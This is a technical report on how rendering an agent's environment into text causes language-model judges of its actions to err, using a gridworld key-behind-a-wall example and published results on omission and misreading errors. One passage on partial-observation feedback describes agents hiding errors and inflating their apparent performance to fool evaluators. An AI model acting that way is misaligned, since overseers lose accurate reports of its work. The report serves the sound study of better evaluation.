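# How rendering environment states into text distorts language-model judges of agent actions

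## How a language model judges actions it only reads about

A language-model judge is a language model used to assess whether another system, the agent, acted well. The agent may be a figure in a simulated maze, a robot arm, or a program that answers customers and issues refunds. The judge has no direct access to the maze, the robot's table or the customer database. It reads a text about them, sometimes with images, and returns a verdict: accept or reject, a score, or a preference between two attempts. Developers use these verdicts to train, grade and monitor agents. A verdict can be wrong because the model reasons badly or because of the text itself, since two descriptions of the same event can get different verdicts.

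In this report, the *state* is the full configuration of the environment, simulated or real, at one moment. A *transition* is a state, the action the agent took in it, and the state that followed. An *episode* is a whole run, which many papers call a trajectory. The *rendering* is the text or image that represents a state or transition in the judge's prompt, and the *renderer* is the program that produces it. *Ground truth* is the correct verdict, which comes either from a program that computes it from the real state or from careful human labellers.

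### From state to verdict

The idea of putting a language model at the end of this chain goes back to *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). To train agents for bargaining games without writing a reward function by hand, they used GPT-3 to supply the reward. A hand-written parser turned the states and actions of an episode into a string. The prompt combined this string with a description of the task, the user's objective (in words or by examples), and a question asking whether the behaviour met the objective. The string was the only part of the prompt with information about what the agent did. A second parser turned the model's answer into a 0 or a 1, which the training algorithm used as the reward.

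Judges still have this shape. The prompt for a single-pass judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026) consists of the instruction, the trajectory, five guidelines and a demand for TRUE or FALSE. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, narrowed the question to single transitions and treated the judge as a function from two descriptions, one of the task and one of the transition, to true or false. In symbols, for a transition *t*:

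verdict = *J*(*c*, *r*(*t*))

Here *r* is the renderer, *c* is the task description and the success criterion, and *J* is the judge. The correct verdict, *y*(*t*), depends on the transition itself, whereas the judge's verdict depends on it only through *r*(*t*). Most of what follows comes from this difference.

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) isolates the effect of *r* by holding recorded runs of software agents fixed and varying only the view that the judge received. Judges lost 31.0% of the verdicts they had gotten right on the full record when several low-level steps appeared as one composite action, 30.9% when part of the work sat behind a delegation to another agent, and 20.3% when a marker replaced the earlier history. These figures pool seven models and four ways of judging, and count a missing verdict as a loss. For judges that answered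 in a single pass, the loss under composite actions was 16.4%, nearly all of it wrong verdicts. Judges that first had to audit their evidence declined to decide more often.

Renderers differ widely in what they keep. Much of the research uses gridworlds, simulated worlds of square cells that an agent moves through one cell at a time. MiniGrid is a library of small gridworlds in which each cell is empty or holds a single wall, door, key, ball, box or goal, as *BabyAI* (2018) describes it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, MiniGrid's standard observation covers only 7×7 cells of the grid, encodes each cell as three numbers for object, colour and condition, and keeps the agent's direction in a separate field. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduced MiniHack, which builds richer tasks out of the old terminal game NetHack. MiniHack can show the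 same view of the map as pixels, as symbols, or as rows of words such as "water floor agent floor wall".

A judge of software agents works from a log, which is often too long for a prompt. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system with a fully deterministic renderer that fits each log into a fixed budget, compacts tool outputs and replaces repeated text with a reference marker. The design of such a renderer determines what information the judge receives.

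### Why people use such judges

There is little need for a judge when a program, called a *verifier*, can check the outcome against the state by fixed rules, for instance by comparing the final database with the one the task required. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this check is often slow, expensive or missing where people want it. In a live system it may even do damage, because grading an agent could mean issuing a real refund. A judge that reads the record needs no access to the system.

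A language-model judge is also cheap enough to run during training. In *Agent World Model* (2026), using GPT-5 as the judge added about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 samples, though the judge also received code-computed differences between states. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) first checked a judge's verdicts against human labels on 296 episodes, where they matched on 90% of the English tasks and 89% of the Chinese ones, and then trained a phone-operating agent on the judge's verdicts. Developers also use judges to grade benchmarks, choose among several attempts and monitor deployed agents for unsafe behaviour.

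A judge makes a *false acceptance* when it approves a bad action and a *false rejection* when it turns down a good one. Quinn and colleagues hold that false acceptance is much worse, because it lets a broken agent ship, while a false rejection only requires a retry. That is a fair account when the judge decides whether an agent is released. It fits training less well, because a judge that keeps rejecting the right action steers the agent away from it.

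Training also gives the agent a reason to exploit whatever the judge cannot see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem for human evaluators who see only observations of the state. In their example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. An empty log could then mean that nothing happened or that an installation failed out of sight. If the evaluator interprets an empty log optimistically, training rewards hiding the errors. They proved that when feedback rests on fixed, partial observations, a policy that is optimal according to the feedback but not in reality will inflate its apparent performance, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes a particular model of how people choose between episodes, and applying it to language-model judges is an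 inference. But the two settings have the same structure, since in both an agent is under pressure to look good to an evaluator with a partial view.

### A key behind a wall

The running example is a 5×5 grid with positions written as (row, column), counting from 0, with row 0 at the top. The agent is at (3,1), a wall is at (2,1), and a key is at (1,1). Each action moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right, and its goal is to reach the key. An action counts as good if it shortens the remaining path to the key.

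The key is two rows straight above the agent, but the wall is in the way, and the shortest path around it takes four steps. The straight-line grid distance, which ignores walls and adds the difference in rows to the difference in columns, is 2. The four possible moves change these numbers as follows.

| Move | Agent ends at | Walking distance (was 4) | Straight-line grid distance (was 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
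| Right | (3,2) | 3 | 3 |
| Left | (3,0) | 3 | 3 |
| Up | (3,1), blocked | 4 | 2 |
| Down | (4,1) | 5 | 3 |

"Move right" is therefore correct, as is its mirror image, even though it increases the agent's straight-line distance from the key. A judge that has an accurate view of the state accepts it. The following three renderings can lead a judge to reject it.

Suppose the renderer lists the agent and the key but no walls. "Up" then looks best because it seems to cut the distance to the key from 2 to 1, while "right" looks like a step away. Even a judge that reasons without error from this text will therefore reject the correct action.

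Now suppose the text includes the wall and reads "agent (3,1), wall (2,1), key (1,1)". Many readers take a pair of numbers as (x, y), horizontal position first. On that reading, the agent and the key share a row, the key is two cells to the west with the wall between them, and "right" lengthens the walk to the key from 4 steps to 5. The numbers are all correct, but these readers have assumed the wrong *coordinate convention*, the rule for what each number in a pair means.

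The last rendering is a character map, with A for the agent, K for the key and # for the wall:

```
.....
.K...
.#...
.A...
.....
```

A person sees at once that the wall blocks the way, but a language model receives a sequence of characters. The cell above the agent comes six characters earlier (five cells and a line break), and the model has to work out from that spacing that the cell is above. The text contains all the necessary information, but if the model miscounts by one column, it places the wall beside the path, and "up" looks right again. The grouping of characters is also a design choice. Pignatelli and colleagues put a space between neighbouring cells in their MiniHack maps so that each cell would form its own token, the unit of text that a language model processes. The section on writing positions discusses how much such choices matter in practice.

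### Omission errors and their floor

If the rendering omits walls, no judge can always tell good moves from bad ones. In a second grid, identical except that (2,1) is empty, "right" is a bad move because the agent could walk up instead. In the original grid it is a good move, but both transitions produce the same text, so a judge that always gives the same verdict for the same text is wrong about one of them.

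If *r*(*t*₁) = *r*(*t*₂) but *y*(*t*₁) ≠ *y*(*t*₂), any judge that reads only the rendering gets at least one of the two wrong. An *omission error* is a wrong verdict that occurs because the renderer left out information that was needed for the correct verdict and that no reader could recover.

The argument also gives a lower bound on a judge's error rate. Suppose 30% of the transitions that share one rendering are bad. A judge that accepts this text errs on 30% of them, and a judge that rejects it errs on 70%. If the judge rejects at random with probability *q*, its expected error rate is 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q* = 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is smallest at *q* = 0, so guessing does not help. In general, if a share *p* of the transitions is bad, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Averaging this minimum over all renderings, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the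 lower bound for the whole evaluation, which depends on the renderer and the mix of transitions. General knowledge, such as that mazes tend to have walls, can help a judge pick the likelier verdict and so reach the bound, but not go below it.

This limit is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, under which no processing of a message can restore a distinction that the message does not carry. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) use the inequality in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* to set a standard for evaluators: a judge must be shown enough to tell apart cases that deserve different verdicts. They tested judges of written answers, not of actions in an environment. On one fact-checking benchmark, they compared three judges whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold. The judges' balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document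 and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

For agents, the cleanest measurement comes from *trajectory-judge*, in which Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each copy. Four of the six fault types, such as refunding the right amount without the required eligibility check, leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A mid-sized model that read only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect these faults, because it read the same text for the faulty run and the original. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. In all 151 pairs that Mohammadi compared, its verdict, stated confidence and reasons were identical. Scoring only the faulty runs would have made the model appear to detect some of the faults.

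Omissions also occur after the record is complete. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, one judge's first step extracts textual evidence for its later steps. An agent had recommended a table partly for its round top and slim legs, which a product photo showed. The extraction dropped the photo's visual details, so the later steps could not confirm a recommendation that the human annotator accepted. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a category for a related failure, the "invisible state change", in which the agent completed the task but no screenshot shows it. These omissions limit only a judge confined to the supplied text, which is why *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for evaluators that can query the environment before they decide.

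### Misreading errors

A *misreading error* is a wrong verdict on a rendering that contained what the judge needed. Every transition that fits the rendering deserves the same verdict, but the judge returns the other one. If the prompt explains its symbols, the character map can cause only misreading errors. With the coordinate list, the kind of error depends on the prompt. If the prompt states that pairs mean (row, column) and the judge still reads them as (x, y), it has misread them. If the prompt doesn't state the order, the text fits two different grids, and the error is an omission that one added sentence would fix.

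In Mohammadi's support desk, the model also misread information it had been given. When it received every step and an instruction to check each one, it caught all the faults that had been invisible in the reply and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. In another type of fault, the reply contained an invented promise that the model could check against the full record. The model flagged one of four such promises every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports something similar for agents that announce success after failing. Giving the judge the full task specification barely changed its ability to rank failures above successes (0.640 before, 0.632 after, with 0.5 as chance), and a checklist of what to look for only partly helped another judge.

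The choice among complete renderings matters because models can misread them. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared ways of writing the same state, such as a sentence about which disks sit on which peg and a matrix of numbers, and found that the form affects performance independently of the information available. Their models were acting rather than judging, so the finding is a reason to test judges for the same effect but doesn't establish it.

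In a real evaluation, the two errors occur together. Sheshanarayana and Goli found that repeating the question with the same reduced record recovered between 22.5% and 33.1% of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact missing steps recovered between 73.6% and 82.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from missing evidence, but not all of it, even allowing for some repeated answers being right by luck.

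The source of the labels determines which errors an evaluation can detect. Pignatelli and colleagues had a human annotator label each MiniHack transition from the same prompt the models received. Agreement with those labels therefore measures how well a model reads the prompt. If the prompt had left out a decisive fact, the annotator would have lacked it too, and the omission would not have shown up in the scores.

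### When the criterion is unclear

Some verdicts are wrong because the judge uses a different criterion from the ground truth, even though the rendering is complete and the judge reads it correctly. For example, a judge might see the full grid, including a wall, and be asked whether "right" brings the agent closer to the key. The move reduces the walking distance but not the straight-line distance. If the ground truth uses walking distance, a judge that answers "no" may have interpreted the position correctly but used straight-line distance.

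Pignatelli and colleagues found a large effect of this sort. When the prompt contained full game screens and named two subgoals, picking up the key and opening the door, Llama 3 70B wrongly marked a subgoal as achieved in 3 of the 85 transitions where the annotator saw none. When the model had to propose the subgoals itself, that number rose to 66. In one sample answer, it proposed "avoid obstacles" as a subgoal and marked it as achieved because the agent had not hit a wall. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can be unfair, since the human labels follow a different list of subgoals. The study used open models from 2024. Stronger models may choose better subgoals, but they would still lack the annotator's list.

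The instruction can matter even when the judge sees everything. Mohammadi gave one judge every step but asked it only about the final reply. The share of runs it flagged was 0.69 higher for runs with faults that do not alter the reply than for clean runs. With an instruction to check each step, the difference was 1.00, meaning the judge flagged every such faulty run and no clean ones. A criterion can also be too strict. In *EVIDENT*, a judge rejected a correct answer because it insisted on evidence from one particular page. The mobile-agent benchmark lists overly strict criteria as a separate error type from invisible changes.

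Changing the rendering will not fix these cases, though it may appear to if the new text happens to steer the judge towards the intended question. It is safer to settle the criterion before comparing renderings. For the grid, the judge should be asked whether the action reduces the number of steps the agent must still walk, around walls, to reach the key. Under that wording, "left" and "right" pass, "up" and "down" fail, and a judge that still rejects "right" either lacked a fact or misread one.

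## Deciding what the judge must be told: rules, obstacles and history

Omitting relevant facts sets a minimum error rate that no judge can beat. Whoever builds a judge should therefore first list the facts a correct verdict depends on, then decide how to write them down. The list should come from the environment and the criterion. Starting from existing text, such as the agent's observations or a debugging log, is risky because its contents were chosen for a different reader.

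### Change one fact and recompute the verdict

The judge needs a fact if changing that fact alone could change the correct verdict. Suppose the agent in the 5×5 grid can only turn on the spot or move forward. It stands at (3,1), with the wall above it and the key beyond the wall, and it moves "forward". If it faces right or left, the move shortens the walk to the key. If it faces up, it hits the wall, and if it faces down, it walks away from the key. A rendering that gives the positions of the agent, wall and key but not the facing direction is identical in all four cases. If the four directions are equally common, half of these moves are good and half are bad, so any judge that reads this text will be wrong half the time on average.

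The table applies the test to the usual candidates. The first three rows use the original grid, where the agent can step in any direction and "right" is a good move.

| Fact | Change made on its own | Effect on the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent must reach (3,0), not the key | "Right" becomes bad |
| Rules of movement | An agent that leaves the bottom edge re-enters at the top | "Right" becomes bad, "down" becomes good |
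| Obstacles | The wall at (2,1) disappears | "Right" becomes bad, "up" becomes good |
| Facing direction | The agent faces up, not right | "Forward" becomes bad |
| Objects carried | The agent no longer holds the key to a locked door on its only route, and the key lies the other way | Walking towards the door becomes bad |
| Earlier steps | A support agent never checked whether the customer was eligible | Issuing the refund becomes bad |
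| State after the action | The cup slips out of the robot's gripper | "Pick up the cup" changes from success to failure |

The rules of movement are the easiest item to forget because the designer takes them for granted. With the wrap-around rule, the agent can reach the key in three steps by walking off the bottom edge. After moving right, it would still be three steps away, so that move no longer brings it closer.

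The designer should run this test from many starting states that the environment can reach, because a single one can mislead. For example, a door with two locks stays shut if someone opens only one, so a test that starts with both locked suggests that neither lock matters. Starting with one lock open shows that the other does matter.

It also makes sense to decide what to include by kind of fact rather than case by case. The renderer should list an extra wall at (0,4), for example, even though it would not change the verdict on any move from (3,1). To identify which walls matter to a move, the renderer would have to work out the paths, and doing so would already produce the verdict. Cropping the map around the agent, which the section on gridworlds discusses, means guessing that distant walls are irrelevant.

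If a simulator has the true state after an action, it is better to print it in the prompt than to leave the judge to infer it. A careful judge can work out the later state if the environment has no randomness and the prompt gives the full earlier state and the rules, but not if the outcome depends on something like a slippery gripper or an unreliable web service. Even when the judge has enough information, it may make a mistake. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a language model infers the state that an agent's tool calls should have produced. Three annotators checked 50 such inferences, each made right after a tool call, and by majority vote found 92% of them correct, which is good for a system with no real database behind it.

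The exception is when the judge is asked whether the agent chose well given what it could know. A cup that slips by bad luck should not change that verdict, and showing the outcome may only lead the judge to reason backwards from it. Whoever writes the criterion therefore has to decide whether it covers the choice or the outcome before listing what the judge must be told.

### When a list is complete

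Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, define precisely when a list is complete. They treat a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, and a target to work out. A set of variables is *sufficient* if learning their values, on top of what one already knows, determines the target. If the target is the verdict, a list of facts is sufficient when any two transitions that agree on every listed fact deserve the same verdict. The smallest sufficient list is usually much shorter than a full description of the state. In some of the planning problems in *QuestBench*, part of the starting state is unspecified but the shortest plan is the same whatever the missing part is, so the right response is "no questions needed".

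*QuestBench* gives reasons to doubt that a judge can reliably say what information it lacks. One of its tests uses Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which a hand moves blocks between a table and stacks. Each problem withheld at most one fact that the solver needed, such as whether block D sits on block B, and the model had to pick the right question from a list of 46 options on average. The best model picked correctly 47% of the time, and only 54% of the time on problems that it could solve when given the missing fact. The models tended not to answer "not sure" when they had that option. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep found the right question in 94% of cases.

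The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were solving problems, not judging actions. Current models probably do better. But *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) found a related weakness: agents that could inspect the state before acting did not, and committed to impossible or potentially dangerous actions. A designer with a simulator can run the one-change test there instead of relying on the judge to notice a gap.

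### Judges that had the rules and the state

If the list gives the judge everything it needs, no errors will come from missing information, but the judge can still misread what it is given. Studies of written plans show how common misreading can be, because the judge in those studies had all the information it needed and a program checked its verdicts.

In Blocksworld, every action has preconditions and effects. For example, the hand may pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. A valid plan meets the preconditions at every step and ends in the goal position. A program called VAL checks exactly whether a plan is valid.

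In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 both wrote plans and judged them. The judge's prompt contained the rules, the starting position, the goal and the plan. Its final verdicts were right on 61 of 100 problems. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. When the plan validator VAL was used as the judge instead, the number of problems solved rose from 55 to 88.

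The figure of 38 out of 45 overstates how often the judge would approve an invalid plan on a single look. The system kept generating plans until the judge approved one or 15 rounds had passed, and the researchers scored only the last verdict. The judge therefore had up to 15 chances to approve an invalid plan. If a judge wrongly approved 18.55% of invalid plans and its errors were independent, it would approve at least one of 15 invalid plans 95% of the time.

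The same group measured that 18.55% rate a year later, when they gave GPT-4 a fixed set of plans, some correct and some deliberately broken. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports this test along with others on an arithmetic puzzle, a graph-colouring problem and a renamed version of Blocksworld.

| Domain | Invalid solutions accepted | Valid solutions rejected |
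|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic) | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld, lower than the 82.4% that these two error rates imply. The error rates are more useful here because they separate the two kinds of mistake.

The last row matters most for anyone writing a renderer. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld, but its actions and conditions have misleading names, so a rule might say that one can "succumb" an object only if "pain" holds for it. The prompt still states every rule, so the renaming removes no information. Of 100 plans built to be correct, GPT-4 accepted 78 with the ordinary names and 3 with the misleading ones. Its accuracy on the whole renamed set still looked respectable, at 79.6%, because it rejected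 almost every plan and so made few false acceptances.

GPT-4 rejected 70 of 100 Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible action, but it correctly named the first impossible action and the unmet precondition in only 8. Asking it to reason step by step before giving a verdict cut false acceptances in Blocksworld from 18.6% to 7.6%, but false rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.9%.

None of these are omission errors, since the prompts contained the rules, the starting state and the goal, and every later state follows from those. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked newer models for a direct verdict on plans from the PlanBench collection, with the goal and the environment described in words. GPT-4o was right in 80.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 99.6%. Misreading has largely disappeared for small, fully described problems. Better models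 cannot fix omissions, so the choice of what to include now accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors.

### What happens when the rules are missing

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, viewed self-judging much more favourably than the earlier Blocksworld studies did. As in those studies, one model both wrote and judged the plans, here with up to ten rounds of criticism. The judge's prompt included the formal definition of the domain, with the preconditions and effects of each action. It also told the model to look up the preconditions of every action, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state.

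With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of correct plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, when five votes decided each verdict. Without voting, it rose from 57.2% to 79.5% on a set with up to seven blocks. The share also rose from 60.7% to 93.2% on a parcel-delivery problem and from 57.7% to 75.2% on a version of MiniGrid. With VAL as the judge, it would have reached 92.7% on the larger Blocksworld set, 95.0% on parcel delivery and 79.8% on MiniGrid, so the model was close to a perfect judge in the last two domains. In Blocksworld, its typical mistake was still to approve a bad plan.

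The difference from 2023 may not be due to the formal definition, because the earlier judge also had the rules, in plain English, and the model, the examples in the planning prompt and the instructions had all changed too. The paper's ablation gives a better idea of what mattered. The researchers removed parts of the judge's prompt one after another and tested it on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks.

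| Judge's prompt | Correct plans at the start | Correct plans at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Domain definition and full instructions | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Definition removed | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-step routine also removed | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| "Verify each action" also removed | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Removing the definition lowered performance by about 5 percentage points. Then removing the two instructions lowered it by another 17, leaving almost no gain from judging. This suggests that telling the judge how to check mattered more than telling it the rules.

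That conclusion is safe for Blocksworld but risky to apply elsewhere. Blocksworld is one of the best-known examples in the planning literature, and a model trained on that literature can recall the rules. A judge that isn't given the definition guesses the most likely rules from general knowledge, and in Blocksworld that guess is right. In an environment with its own rules, such as a shop that refunds opened goods only within seven days, the guess would often be wrong. The researchers did not repeat the ablation on the renamed Blocksworld, where memory would not have helped.

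The ablation also measured how many final plans were correct, not how many verdicts were wrong. The planner kept the definition in its own prompt throughout, so the plans reaching the judge already reflected the rules. Every version of the judge's prompt contained the starting position and the goal, so the experiment did not test a judge that lacks the state.

### A judge that cannot see the room

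In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) set out to clean up recordings of people performing chores in a simulated home, taken from the TEACh dataset. The recordings contain detours and mistakes that a robot should not learn. A judge went through each recording line by line, marked actions to remove, and noted any that were missing. The prompt printed in the paper has slots for only the goal and the list of actions. It does not include what is in the room, where things are, or which appliances are on.

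A judge with this prompt can find faults within the list or between the list and the goal. The study's examples include a person who picks up a remote control while cooking, and one who slices the bread but never assembles the sandwich. The judge cannot tell whether an action was possible in the actual room. "Pick up the knife" reads the same whether the knife is on the counter or in a closed drawer, and "slice the bread" is a missing step only if the bread is still whole. Even one of the study's successful corrections, which removed an action that switched off a microwave before anyone had switched it on, is right only if the microwave was off when the recording began.

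In one false alarm, the goal was to set the dinner table, and the listed steps were to pick up a plate, place it on the table, pick up a plate and place it on the table. The judge marked the second pick-up as redundant, although the person was laying a second plate. Hariharan and colleagues attribute errors like this to weak context-sensitive reasoning. But the list calls both objects "Plate", so it would read the same if the person had picked up and placed a single plate twice, in which case the judge would have been right. The goal makes two plates more likely, and a better judge might have guessed that, but the renderer would have to write "plate 1" and "plate 2" to remove the ambiguity.

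In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the faulty steps, and 93% of the steps it marked were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% and raised no false alarms. With repeated rounds of criticism and revision, Gemini 2.5 reached 89% and 99% on the same two measures. These scores compare the judge with people who had labelled the actions in 100 recordings as necessary or unnecessary, a task the researchers call partly subjective. They do not measure how many impossible actions the judge would catch. The recordings are also a poor test of that, because people had carried out the recorded actions in the simulator. A developer who used the same prompt to screen untried plans written by a model could not expect similar results.

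### When to stop adding

Giving the judge all the available information lengthens the prompt, and a longer prompt can make a model worse at using what it contains. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. As the input grew, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could retrieve every relevant passage without error. It also fell when the added text was mostly blank space or when the evidence came directly before the question. An irrelevant fact may therefore worsen the judge's decision even if the judge correctly ignores it.

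Judges may be less fragile than these models, which were solving problems. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) added irrelevant information to the prompts of models that judge whether requests and answers are safe. Most of them scored about the same as before. Relevant background helped consistently on one of the two test sets and made no significant difference on the other. Mohammadi's support desk results suggest the same for short records. With the instruction held fixed, adding the agent's roughly six steps to its final reply made no measurable difference to how well the judge caught faults visible in the reply. None of these studies tested judges of actions on very long logs, where the danger should be greatest.

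A judge can also fail to use a fact that isn't buried. Mohammadi showed one judge every step but asked it only about the reply. It caught all 100 refunds that lacked the eligibility check or had the wrong amount. Most of its misses were runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, and it flagged only 6 of those 50 runs. Instructing the judge to check each step removed these misses, so a judge sometimes needs to be told to check a fact as well as shown it.

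The designer can stop adding facts when no omitted fact passes the one-change test. To check this, the designer takes a sample of transitions, changes each omitted fact in the simulator, and recomputes the correct verdict. If the verdict never changes, the fact stays out. The designer then checks each included fact and drops it if the others already determine it, unless working it out is hard enough that printing it measurably improves the verdicts. For history, the test often leaves only a few events, such as the completed eligibility check. The next section covers how to summarise them. Most websites and phones have no simulator, so the designer has to make the changes by hand or in thought, and the list will be less certain.

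Some facts are only rarely needed to decide a verdict. If leaving one out makes 0.1% of transitions undecidable, it adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the lowest possible error rate, because the better of the two verdicts is right at least half the time. That may be acceptable for a much shorter prompt when the judge only grades a fixed set of runs. Leaving the fact out is more dangerous during training, because an agent that earns reward in those situations will learn to bring them about.

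The judge doesn't need to be told rules that a program already enforces. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* found that actions with unmet preconditions were the most frequent failure, and recommends that developers block them with a validator. If a program rejects every move into a wall before the judge is asked, the prompt can leave out the rule about walking into walls. The prompt still has to show the wall, because whether "right" was a good move depends on the route around it.

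## Choosing how to write positions

Once the designer knows which facts the judge needs, the designer can write them as number pairs, a character map, sentences, a list of connected cells, or a data structure such as JSON. These formats can hold the same information, but each requires the judge to do a different calculation to reach the answer. A format works well if that calculation takes only a few easy steps, so the best choice depends on the question as well as the model.

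The studies that compare formats asked models to move through grids, find paths through mazes, solve puzzles or answer questions about positions, but none asked a model to judge another agent's action. A text that makes it hard to find a path to a key probably also makes it hard to tell whether a step led towards the key, but that is an inference. The scores themselves do not apply to judges, because a solver has to get a whole series of moves right, while a judge of one transition has to get only one comparison right.

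### Number pairs and their axes

For the 5×5 grid, a coordinate list reads "agent (3,1), key (1,1), wall (2,1)". To locate the key relative to the agent, the reader subtracts the agent's coordinates from the key's and gets (−2, 0). The subtraction is easy, but it is harder to know which direction −2 refers to.

A coordinate pair may start with the row or the column, the vertical number may increase downwards or upwards, and the horizontal number may increase to the right or to the left, which gives eight possible layouts. Programmers usually count rows from the top, as the example does, while school geometry puts the horizontal number first and counts upwards. Research prompts also vary. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, put the column first and count from the top left. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, follow school geometry.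 In a game prompt that Wong and colleagues print, the agent is at (5,5) and an airplane at (5,3) is two steps to its west. The row must therefore come first, but readers have to infer this.

A reader with the wrong convention pictures a rotated or mirrored grid. Every distance in that grid is still correct, including the length of the walk around the wall, but words such as "right" and "up" refer to the wrong directions. So a reader who takes the pairs as (x, y) rejects "right" if the prompt gives only the starting positions and the action. If the prompt also gives the agent's new position, (3,2), the same reader correctly finds that the walk shrank from 4 steps to 3. Printing the state after the action therefore protects the verdict against a misread convention, as long as the criterion is about distance.

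Stating the convention takes one sentence, but weak models may not follow it. Sidhu and Hockenmaier told their models that the z axis was vertical, and the smaller ones still confused it with the y axis. Labeling each number, as in "row 3, column 1", may be safer because the convention then appears with every position.

### Character maps

With its line break, each row of the example map takes up six characters. If the count starts at 0, the cell at row *r* and column *c* is character number

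6*r* + *c*

The agent is character 19, the wall 13 and the key 7. Horizontal neighbours are 1 character apart and vertical neighbours are 6 apart. To see that the wall blocks the way up, the reader has to connect character 19 with character 13 rather than 12 or 14. In a grid *n* cells wide, the vertical gap is *n* + 1, so it grows as the map gets wider. Closeness in the text can also mislead, because the last cell of one row and the first cell of the next are only 2 characters apart but lie at opposite edges of the grid.

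Before a language model receives the text, a program called a tokenizer also cuts it into tokens of one or more characters. It may turn a row of five dots into a single token and the row ".A..." into three. The number of tokens between a cell and the one above it then changes from row to row, and the model has to recover the columns from pieces of unequal length. Pignatelli and colleagues put spaces between cells to prevent this, though in the 5×5 grid the spaces would increase the distance between neighboring cells to 2 characters horizontally and 10 vertically.

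Merged cells are probably not the whole problem. The character grid in Li and colleagues' maze study puts every cell in quotation marks, separates the cells with commas and numbers the rows, as in `Row 1: ['#', '.', '.', '.']`. Most of the models they tested still did much worse with this grid than with a list of connections. Even when the cells are clearly separated, a model must find the same column in two different rows, and the columns have no numbers.

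### Sentences and the point of view

A sentence such as "the key is two steps north of the agent" spares the reader from subtracting coordinates. But such sentences cover only the relations their writer expected to matter. If they all describe objects relative to the agent, a reader who wants to know where the wall is relative to the key still has to calculate it. Covering every pair would take 45 sentences for ten objects.

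A sentence can also leave out half of a spatial relation and still look complete. Wong and colleagues print an observation that lists a bird "9 steps away" without giving a direction. In the example grid, "the key is 2 steps away" would fit six cells, so a judge that picked the wrong one would be making an omission error.

Directions can be relative to the map (north, east) or to the agent (ahead, left). If the agent at (3,1) faces right, the key is on its left. After the agent turns left, the key is straight ahead. With map directions, only the agent's heading changes when it turns. If the directions are agent-centred, the renderer has to rewrite every sentence, and the reader has to notice that no object moved.

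Sidhu and Hockenmaier measured how much harder agent-centred directions are for models than directions fixed to the grid. Their dataset, GSU, describes grids only in words and coordinates. An agent that starts at (0,0) and goes "right 2, forward 1" ends at (2,1) if directions are fixed to the grid. If it turns to face each direction it moves in, it ends at (3,0). In one task, models had to write instructions for a path given as coordinates. Qwen2.5-72B got every path right with fixed directions but only 47% right with agent-centred ones, and GPT-4o fell from 89% to 67%. In the reverse task, GPT-4o followed one-step agent-centred instructions perfectly but reached the right cell only 44% of the time with four steps. Models often worked out the new heading correctly and then took the next step as if the agent had never turned.

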